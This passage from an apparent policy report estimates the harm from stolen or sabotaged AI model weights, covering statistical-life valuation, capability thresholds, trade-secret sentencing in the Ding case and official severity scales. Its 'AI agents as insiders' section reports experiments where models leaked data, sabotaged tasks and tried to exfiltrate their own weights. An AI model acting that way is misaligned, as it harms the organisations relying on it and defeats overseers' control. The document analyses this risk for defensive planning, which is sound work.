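Suppose the $5 billion attack would also kill 200 people. American agencies put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the 200 deaths add $2.84 billion to the attack's harm, and the theft's expected harm rises from $100 million to about $157 million.

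The figure depends on the year and the agency. The transport department raises its figure with inflation and real incomes, and used $9.1 million for 2012. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, but it withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, in a comment quoted in the Federal Register (2026). The withdrawal halved the value that the commission's method would assign to children killed in an attack on a school.

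Some analysts refuse to convert deaths into dollars. One reason is moral, since they do not accept that a death and a damaged building belong in the same sum. Another is that the method is based on small risks spread over many people and may not hold for mass death. A million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, far more than the survivors could pay. The total also leaves out what might follow a mass-casualty attack, such as a war. An analyst with these doubts can report deaths and dollar losses separately, which in the example gives four expected deaths and $100 million.

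*AI Emergency Preparedness* includes foreign theft of model weights as one of its three scenarios. It considers whether the assumptions behind the scenarios are plausible, but doesn't argue for an exact likelihood. Plausibility is enough to justify a hotline or an emergency drill, but it doesn't help a government choose between spending $100 million and $10 billion.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

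Developers publish whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas some AI laws set theirs in deaths and dollars. Developers don't publish estimates of how much a stolen model would raise the chance of an attack, so an analyst can use the model's threshold status as a stand-in for severity and treat the theft of a model above the threshold as more serious.

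On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to which it had given that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
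- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. An intelligence service would find both abilities useful.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That judgement does not apply to a stolen copy. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into cyber abuse, but a thief could train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among the protections for Astra and similar models. The encryption is presumably meant to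 protect against copying, since it would not stop customers from misusing the model.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it also released in September, as able to give someone with a basic technical background significant help making known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that non-specialists missed. Anthropic tested the model without the safeguards in its products, so the results describe roughly what a thief would get.

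The CB-1 rating matters little for the intelligence service in the worked case, because a state with its own weapons laboratories doesn't need help suited to a person with basic training. The rating would matter a great deal if the service passed the model on or lost control of its copy. CB-2 is more relevant to a state, but a pass-or-fail rating alone would not show how much the theft of Mythos 5 could help one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 account of tests that also covers Mythos 5, the company put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

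The developer also decides where the threshold lies. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its safety policy. The old wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could meet the old wording but not the new one, and its theft would do the same harm whichever wording applied. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the assessment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights Anthropic's reliance on human-intensive evaluations.

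Another Anthropic threshold covers AI research, which a stolen model might speed up for the thief. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from real engineering problems, while Anthropic would expect about 85% from a model that could replace its research staff. The company has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Banerjee's hypothetical fivefold speed-up therefore looks too high for a theft of Opus 5.5.

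None of these ratings includes a probability or an estimate of damage. A "Critical" rating doesn't indicate how many attacks a thief would launch, how many would get past defenders who are fixing the same flaws, or what each would destroy. The ratings also don't show whether the country would lose more from the theft of Astra or of Opus 5.5, because hacking and weapons-making have no common scale.

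### A small chance of a very large harm

The worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in an expected-harm estimate. Suppose a theft raises the chance of a $1 trillion harm, such as an engineered pandemic, by one percentage point. A harm of that size is equivalent to about 70,000 deaths at $14.2 million a life. The expected loss is $10 billion, about 17 times the $577 million it would cost to rebuild the worked case's model after six months.

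The result rests almost wholly on the 1%, which is a guess:

| Added chance of a $1 trillion harm | Expected loss | Compared with $577 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | About one-sixth |
| 0.0577% | $577 million | Equal |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 1.7 times |
| 1% | $10 billion | 17 times |
| 5% | $50 billion | 87 times |

The two measures are equal when the added chance is about one in 1,700. No test or historical record would let an analyst distinguish that from one in 100 or one in 10,000. Published estimates of AI catastrophe don't help much, because they concern other events. *AI Emergency Preparedness* cites an estimate by Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, but that covers AI as a whole, and nobody can calculate from it how much one theft would add.

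Asking more people may not solve the problem. If nine experts say 0.01% and the tenth says 5%, their average is about 0.5% and the expected loss is $5.1 billion, 98% of which comes from the tenth expert's estimate.

The estimate should still include the tail. Leaving it out sets the chance at zero, which is also a guess, and Astra's test results make that guess hard to defend. The break-even point is more useful than the $10 billion figure. A government that thinks the added chance is clearly above one in 1,700 should treat the possible catastrophe as a bigger loss than the cost of the model, even if it can't say how much bigger.

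### What attackers could have downloaded anyway

A theft adds less to the chance of an attack if the thief could soon have obtained an equally capable model legally. Under this marginal test, the theft is responsible for harm only to the extent that comparable models are not openly available.

For cyberattacks, the relevant lag is the time by which open models trail the best closed ones, which the UK AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the lower figure on 70 tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including one in which the attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2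 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no active defenders.

Suppose the developer in the worked case releases its model on the day of the theft, and the thief needs two months to get its copy running. The thief's own country would build an equally capable model six months after the theft. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, the theft gives the thief two extra months of use. If the open model takes seven months, the theft gives the thief four extra months, because its own country's model arrives first. At the invented rate of $157 million a year, the expected harm is $26 million in the first case and $52 million in the second.

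The lag could be much longer for the models that matter most. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks and could not manage the hardest levels of exploit development. Someone who stole Astra might therefore have its abilities to themselves for longer than seven months.

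The cyber figure also cannot be applied to weapons, because AISI says that its results support no inference about other capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, based on external data, but a model close to the frontier overall can still be far behind it in biology.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo points out that a stolen model stays dangerous after its developer has built a better one. This is compatible with the marginal test, because a better closed model doesn't reduce what the thief can do with the stolen one. Attackers no longer need the stolen copy once an equally good open model is available.

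A thief who publishes the weights does a different kind of harm. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same abilities without the same safeguards. Publication would end that time at once. If publication gave each of 50 criminal groups an extra 1% chance of carrying out an attack that does $1 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $500 million, more than three times the figure for the single state attack above.

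### The cost of stopping a data centre

A saboteur may steal nothing, so the first loss to count is what the victim can no longer use. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris describe touring a large AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The brothers asked the site's head of security how long it would take to reopen, and he answered: "A year? Six months at least."

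TIME summarised the claim as a $20,000 attack that could stop a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. One way to price the stoppage is by the capital that stands idle:

Idle capital = cost of the facility × months idle ÷ useful life in months

Harris and Harris don't give the facility's useful life. If the facility depreciates evenly over five years, six months of idleness costs $200 million and a year costs $400 million, or 10,000 to 20,000 times what the attacker spent. Five years is reasonable for chips but short for buildings and power equipment, and a ten-year life would halve the loss.

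The evidence for the attack is thin. The cost comes from one operator and the repair time from one security chief. Outsiders can't check either figure, because Harris and Harris redacted the component and the method at their sources' request. An operator also told them that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so it may cost more than $20,000 at sites that have made them. The brothers told TIME about a real attack on a component at a similar data centre that would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded, but TIME did not name the company or the part.

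Repairs could also take longer than a year. Many critical components have waiting lists of several years, and Chinese companies make a large share of them. Harris and Harris expect China to let deliveries run late if it is competing with the United States to build the most powerful AI. China could then prolong the closure of a data centre that its own saboteur had damaged.

The cost of idle capital excludes repairs, lost sales and the delay to research. If the site provides a tenth of the developer's computing power, and research slows in proportion, a six-month closure delays research by about 18 days. If the site houses the only cluster big enough for the next training run, the delay could be the full six months.

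The cost of sabotage to the model itself is harder to estimate because it depends on when the fault is found. A developer that finds a hidden fault before release may have to repeat a $1 billion training run. If nobody finds it until the model is running part of a power grid, the loss is the damage the fault does there, and the analyst again has to guess at probabilities.

A state could also combine theft and sabotage. National-security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might copy what it needs from a lab close to a breakthrough, then disrupt the lab's work in ways it could deny while Chinese companies finish the work themselves. In the worked case, the thief's country would already have the current model, so a six-month stoppage at the developer would let it catch up on the next one.

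## What loss have courts found when insiders took AI secrets?

A judge who sentences someone for stealing a trade secret has to estimate the loss, even if the estimate is doubtful. In the worked case, a judge would do this only if the insider who helped the intelligence service were caught and convicted. Depending on the estimate, the insider's sentence could be less than two years in prison or more than 20.

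### How the Sentencing Guidelines define loss

Federal judges start with the Sentencing Guidelines, which convert the facts of a crime into an offence level, and that level into a sentencing range in months. Judges must calculate the range but may sentence above or below it. In theft cases, the range depends heavily on the loss, which is the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm from the crime that the offender could reasonably have foreseen. Intended loss is the financial harm that the offender purposely tried to cause, even if that harm was unlikely.

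The judge needs only a reasonable estimate of the loss. For trade secrets, the guidelines mention what the owner spent developing the information, which is the cost method of valuing an asset, and how far its value fell because of the theft, which is close to the income method. If there was a loss but nobody can reasonably work it out, the judge uses the offender's gain instead. All of these are amounts of money, so a rival state's military or intelligence advantage adds nothing to the loss.

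Under the federal sentencing guidelines, someone convicted of stealing trade secrets starts at offense level 6, and the loss can add as many as 30 levels. Effective 1 November 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the dollar thresholds for loss, mostly by 33% to 43%, to account for inflation since 2014. The guidelines add two more levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country. If the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, the increase is four levels instead, and the final offense level can't be lower than 14.

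The table gives the ranges for someone with no criminal record, before any other adjustments.

| Loss | Levels added | Range for the theft alone | Range if meant to benefit a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 or less | 0 | 0–6 months | 15–21 months |
| More than $200,000 | 10 | 21–27 months | 33–41 months |
| More than $5 million | 18 | 51–63 months | 78–97 months |
| More than $90 million | 24 | 97–121 months | 151–188 months |
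| More than $750 million | 30 | 188–235 months | 292–365 months |

In the worked case, if a judge used the $1 billion training cost as the loss, the bottom row would apply and the insider would face about 24 to 30 years. If the judge instead used the fall in the model's value, the top row might apply, because a copy that stays secret doesn't reduce the developer's sales. The insider would then face 15 to 21 months.

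Intended loss doesn't resolve this, because an insider who wants a foreign state to have the model may not be trying to cost the developer money, and would probably prefer that the developer never learn of the theft.

The maximum sentence for each count also limits how far a judge can follow the longest ranges. One count of economic espionage carries at most 15 years and one count of trade-secret theft at most 10, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A judge could exceed those limits only by adding up the sentences for several counts. The table stops at $750 million, so a $100 billion theft would get the same increase as the worked case's $1 billion.

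### What Linwei Ding took

The case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, is the clearest test of these rules on AI secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes secrets about Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Google used all of these to train and run large models.

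Reports count the stolen material in different ways, none of which helps establish its value. Mint says that prosecutors described more than 500 confidential files at trial, while NDTV Profit says the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. The Justice Department counts more than 2,000 pages. Infobae reports about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. The 105 were probably documents, not pages, since Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) describes the jury going through more than 100 documents.

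By June 2022 Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. He told Google about neither. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

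A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

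### Why the espionage counts failed

On 20 August 2026, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions but left the seven theft convictions in place. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding did during the months when he copied the files.

Prosecutors relied on Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. The timing mattered because he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads. According to the judge's order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to hand secrets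 to anyone in it.

The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's incompetence can also weaken proof of intent. Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The court's ruling doesn't measure the harm to national security, because it concerned what Ding knew and intended while he was copying, and a theft can harm a country whatever the thief had in mind. A conviction for espionage would not have shown that China gained anything either. In the worked case, an insider who believed the buyer was an ordinary company might escape both the espionage charge and the four extra levels, even though an intelligence service would still have the weights.

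### What each side said Google lost

Prosecutors asked for almost six years in prison for a former Google engineer (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Under the loss table then in force, a first offender would have faced that long a sentence only if the loss was more than $3.5 million, assuming the only other increase was the two levels for taking secrets abroad. Prosecutors may have counted other increases, so this figure is only a rough guide to the loss they had in mind.

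The defence for Ding, a former Google engineer, put Google's actual loss at zero. It also argued that prosecutors couldn't show he had meant to cause financial harm, so the correct sentencing range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. Its memo attacked "the government's intended-loss theory", which suggests that prosecutors relied on what Ding hoped to do because he had achieved so little.

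The defence could point to Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company going. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone or even opened the files after uploading them, The Wire China reported.

This is a good argument that Google hadn't yet lost any sales. It is a weaker argument that the loss was zero under every measure, because Google spent money developing the secrets whether or not Ding read them. But counting the full development cost as the loss would treat the files as if Ding had destroyed them, when Google could still build chips from the same designs.

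Proving a large intended loss would have posed a different problem, because prosecutors would have had to show which of Google's revenues Ding was trying to reduce. According to Reuters, some of the stolen chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. But a start-up selling computing power in China might have succeeded without taking any business from Google.

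### The sentence

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a fine and just over $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, both drawing on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, give the fine as $25,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, possibly missing a zero.

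The guideline range was zero to six months. Chhabria said this didn't reflect how serious the offence was, and he found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". He described the theft as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", though 12 days earlier he had used the word "feeble". Both descriptions can be right if he thought that Ding had copied the files systematically but then handled the business badly.

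Accounts of the hearing give the sentencing range, zero to six months, but no loss figure from Judge Chhabria. He could have found a small loss and still reached that range, which applies to a first offender at any offense level up to 8. The theft itself starts at level 6, and many first offenders get a two-level reduction. With that reduction and no other increases, a loss of up to $40,000 would have led to the same range. The range does show that any loss he counted was small and that he did not add four levels for benefiting a foreign government.

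The restitution also doesn't measure what the secrets were worth. If Chhabria had counted $189,000 as the loss, the table then in force would have added ten levels, and the range would have started at 15 months or more. A court can make an offender repay some of a victim's expenses for taking part in an investigation and prosecution, but the guidelines exclude the cost of helping prosecutors from the loss. Google's restitution may therefore consist largely of such expenses.

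In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government thus treated the theft as a matter of foreign policy six weeks after a court sentenced Ding to less than a year for it. The two decisions had different purposes, and neither produced a public estimate of the harm to the United States. Ding is appealing his conviction.

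### Cases with better evidence of loss

Defendants in other trade-secret cases have also argued that the owner lost nothing. In *United States of America v. Shan Shi*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over foam used in offshore drilling, the defence put the loss at zero. Defendants can make this argument in almost any case in which the owner kept its secret and the thief hadn't sold much.

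A wind-turbine case shows what it takes to prove a large loss. The American company AMSC supplied control software and equipment to Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker. Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee in Austria to copy the software, installed it in turbines and stopped paying for AMSC's products. After a jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, the judge found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million.

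AMSC could show priced contracts, a large customer that had left, and turbines running the stolen code, so an analyst could compare the company's expected and actual sales. In the Ding case there was no product and no lost customer, so prosecutors had to base their argument on his plans.

Even the Sinovel figure is less precise than it looks. At the time, $550 million was the highest threshold in the loss table, so the judge did not need to decide whether the true loss was $560 million or $1 billion. Courts in criminal cases often find only that the loss exceeds a threshold, because sentencing requires nothing more.

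Some loss figures are negotiated. In Liming Li's trade-secret case in California, the defendant's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025) records that the two sides agreed on a loss of about $206,582.29 as part of his guilty plea. Each side had reasons to accept that number that had little to do with the secret's value, such as avoiding a trial, so a figure given to the cent is not necessarily a measurement of that value.

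Development cost can serve as the measure of loss when nobody has sold anything. In the Justice Department's *Response to Defendant's Sentencing Position* (2016), prosecutors based the loss on the cost of developing stolen technical orders, which are manuals for military equipment. The approach suits government technology, which often has no market price. An AI lab could likewise use its computing bills to show development cost, but the defence would reply, as Ding's did, that the lab still has everything it paid for.

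Restitution can be small even when the secrets are clearly sensitive. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. The Justice Department reports that he was sentenced to 46 months in prison, fined $100,000 and ordered to pay $77,408 in restitution. The restitution is less than half of what Ding has to pay, though missile detection surely matters no less to national security than Google's data centres.

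In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, took confidential files before he left in 2016 and later joined Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors sought 27 months in prison, the middle of his guideline range, in the Justice Department's *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020). The court sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to pay $756,499.22 in restitution and a $95,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

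Two years earlier, Uber had settled a civil lawsuit over the same technology by giving Google's sister company Waymo shares worth about $245 million, more than 300 times the restitution. Uber was also paying to end a damaging trial, so the settlement probably overstates what the files were worth. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too large to simply quote either one as the loss.

In the worked case, the developer would have very little of the evidence that AMSC had. It could prove what it had spent on training, but it would struggle to show that its income had fallen at all.

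The new loss table will also lower some of the offence-level increases. A loss of $160,000, for example, adds ten levels under the old table and eight under the new one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal 2024 would have received lower sentences under the amended amounts. Dollar losses are therefore a better basis than offence levels for comparing court cases from before and after November 2026.

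### South Korea's larger estimates

South Korean officials put figures on technology leaks more readily. The National Intelligence Service estimated the damage from industrial technology leaked abroad in the five years to 2022 at about 25 trillion won (roughly $19 billion). In 2023, prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with taking plans for a chip factory to build a copy in China. They put the loss at at least 300 billion won (about $230 million), although the copy had never been built.

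The case resembles Ding's in that both involved an insider, a rival business in China and no finished product. But Korean prosecutors gave their figure at the start of the case, before the defence could challenge it. American prosecutors can make equally alarming claims at that stage. Infobae cites officials who warned that thefts like Ding's could let a rival skip steps worth years of work and large investments. At an American sentencing, however, someone has to defend the number before a judge, and in Ding's case the sentencing range didn't reflect the number in any form.

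The Korean figures still give the public some idea of what is at stake, even when a leak has not yet caused any lost sales. But it would be wrong to compare the $230 million for a factory that was never built with Sinovel's $550 million and conclude that the first theft was a bit less than half as bad as the second.

### What insider incidents cost an ordinary firm

A company budgeting for insider threats will probably come across surveys by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm. The 2025 edition, sponsored by the security company DTEX, put the average annual cost at $17.4 million per organisation. It covered 7,868 incidents at 349 organisations, or about 23 each, so the average cost per incident was around $770,000.

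Most of this is what firms spent on monitoring, investigating, containing the problem and repairing the damage. The survey counts careless mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong person, along with deliberate acts such as selling it, and carelessness caused more than half of the incidents. DTEX sells products for managing insider risk, so it benefits from high figures, though that alone doesn't make them wrong.

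A bigger difficulty is that every organisation in the sample had already had at least one serious insider incident, so the survey can't be used to estimate how likely a lab is to have one. Its results also can't be scaled up to a theft of weights. In the worked case, the developer might spend a few million dollars on investigators and new access controls. The survey's method would count that spending but leave out the four months that the thief's country had gained.

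### AI agents as insiders

The insiders so far have been people, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat some AI models as insiders too. Like an employee, a model working inside a government agency can have authorised access and use it to do harm. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents built on it can work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

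In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights out. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't establish how a model will act in ordinary use, so their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes further than their evidence. But they are right that there is a gap in the rules. Many insider-risk programmes apply to "a person" or to "personnel", and so may not cover an AI agent with the same access.

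AI agents also change the risk that comes with access. Nevo's example of 50 employees assumed that they act independently, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and faults. If a certain kind of instruction makes one copy leak a file, it may well make all of them do so. The chance of any leak could be lower than with 50 people, but the loss from a leak could be far larger.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing such models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and tightening controls as problems appear. If an agent copied a lab's weights to an outside server because of a fault in its training, a criminal court would be of little help in estimating the damage. There might be no one to convict, and without a conviction no judge would have to calculate a loss.

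## Which official severity scales exist, and how would they grade a theft of weights?

Several governments grade incidents on fixed severity scales to help them decide how urgently to respond, and they can do this without a conviction or even a suspect. They designed most of these scales for leaked intelligence or for cyberattacks that stop services, so a secretly copied model fits them badly. Recent AI laws define incidents that a developer must report, but do not grade them. RAND's security levels grade a lab's defences and developers' capability thresholds grade a model's abilities, so neither grades the severity of a loss.

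The table shows how each scale or law would treat the worked case on the day the developer discovers the theft. For the two British rows, the lab is assumed to be in Britain.

| Scale or law | What it covers | The worked case |
|---|---|---|
| US classification levels | Damage expected if government secrets get out | No grade |
| US intelligence damage assessments | Compromised classified intelligence | No assessment required |
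| US cyber severity schema, 0 to 5 | Effect on the country | Probably level 3 |
| CISA's scoring system, 0 to 100 | Eight weighted factors | Perhaps mid-scale, but CISA's own settings are not public |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 6 to 1 | Effect on services, government and organisations | Probably category 3 |
| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre, 1 to 5 | Financial loss and number of organisations affected | No grade |
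| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | Report within five days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | No report unless someone is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | No report unless someone is hurt |

### Damage to government secrets

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets US officials classify information at three levels. The level depends on how much damage to national security they could reasonably expect if the information got out:

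- **Confidential:** damage
- **Secret:** serious damage
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage

According to the Federal Register, the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, but doesn't have to quantify it. The definitions of the classification levels set no threshold in deaths or dollars. Higher levels have stricter rules for vetting, storage and access.

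Officials choose a classification level in advance, based on the damage they expect disclosure to cause, so it doesn't measure the damage from a particular leak. A Top Secret file has the same level whether a foreign spy copies it or an employee leaves it on a train and gets it back an hour later.

The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A private lab's weights normally meet none of these conditions, so they have no classification level, however dangerous the model is. Nuclear weapons design is a well-known exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it no matter who produces it, but few people would argue that the Act covers a general-purpose model.

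If the government owned the weights in the worked case, an official could easily defend classifying them as Secret, because a rival state would gain up to four months' use of a model it could not yet build. A model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities might justify Top Secret. The order gives no way to settle disagreements between officials who choose different levels.

When classified intelligence leaks, US intelligence agencies carry out a damage assessment, an inquiry into what they lost and the consequences. *Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules. The directive dates from June 2014, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*, and is still listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

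A suspected compromise is enough to require an assessment if it may damage national security. If the intelligence came from one agency and affects only that agency, its head runs the inquiry. Otherwise the agencies concerned carry out a joint one. Among other things, the assessors must establish:

- what got out, how much of it, and in what circumstances
- how long the compromise lasted, and the useful life of the systems involved
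- whether a foreign party took part
- the actual or potential damage to national security
- how likely the material is to spread further, and with what consequences

In the worked case, the assessors would find that a foreign service had a complete copy of the model for three months before anyone noticed. They would estimate that the lead would stay useful for about six months and the model's dangerous abilities for much longer. They would also have to judge whether the service might pass its copy on.

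These are the right questions to ask after a theft, but the directive does not require assessors to give a grade or a dollar figure. Officials therefore can't easily use the results to rank thefts.

The directive also covers only classified national intelligence, so it would not require the agencies to assess the loss of a private lab's weights. It would require an assessment if the insider also took a version of the model that the lab had trained on classified intelligence, because that intelligence might be recoverable from the copy.

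President Trump's 2026 orders on AI did not change this. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June, sets up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

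The testing process is classified, but the order does not classify the models. It provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection for developers, which suggests that the weights remain their private property. A spy who stole the NSA's test results would probably compromise classified information, but one who stole the model from the developer's servers would not.

Two AI policy documents from 29 September provide no way to grade a theft. One is an order that directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The other is an accord that six technology companies signed with the White House, which commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive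 Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises.

### The US cyber severity schema

The American scale for cyber incidents covers private companies. It is part of the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, which defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems.

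Copying weights over a lab's network fits that definition even if nothing stops working and the insider had permission to use the network. Bugging a meeting room, which prosecutors accuse the former OpenAI engineer of doing, probably doesn't fit, and neither does memorising a training method and describing it to a rival. The schema therefore leaves out some of the easiest ways to steal algorithmic secrets.

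The schema has six levels. The wording below condenses CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, and "national interests" is short for a list that includes national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties, and public health and safety.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
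| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on national interests |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect them |
| 0 | Baseline | Highly unlikely to affect them, or inconsequential |

Nobody knows about the theft for the first three months of the worked case, so it has no level. On the day of discovery, it belongs above level 1 but below level 5, because a foreign intelligence service has a model that its country could not have built for another three months, but there is no sign of an imminent attack.

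Level 3 seems the best fit, but the word "demonstrable" may not apply. The service may have used the model for only a month, inside its own offices, and left no victim who could show any damage. An official who interprets the word strictly could choose level 2. One who knew that the model could break into well-defended systems without human help could argue for level 4.

The theft and publication of the Democratic National Committee's emails is a partial comparison. In 2016, Nathaniel Gleicher, a former director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, said it would probably be at level 3, according to Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy*. Like a theft of weights, it stopped no essential service. But the emails were published during an election, so everyone could see the effects. There would be no such evidence if a state kept stolen weights to itself.

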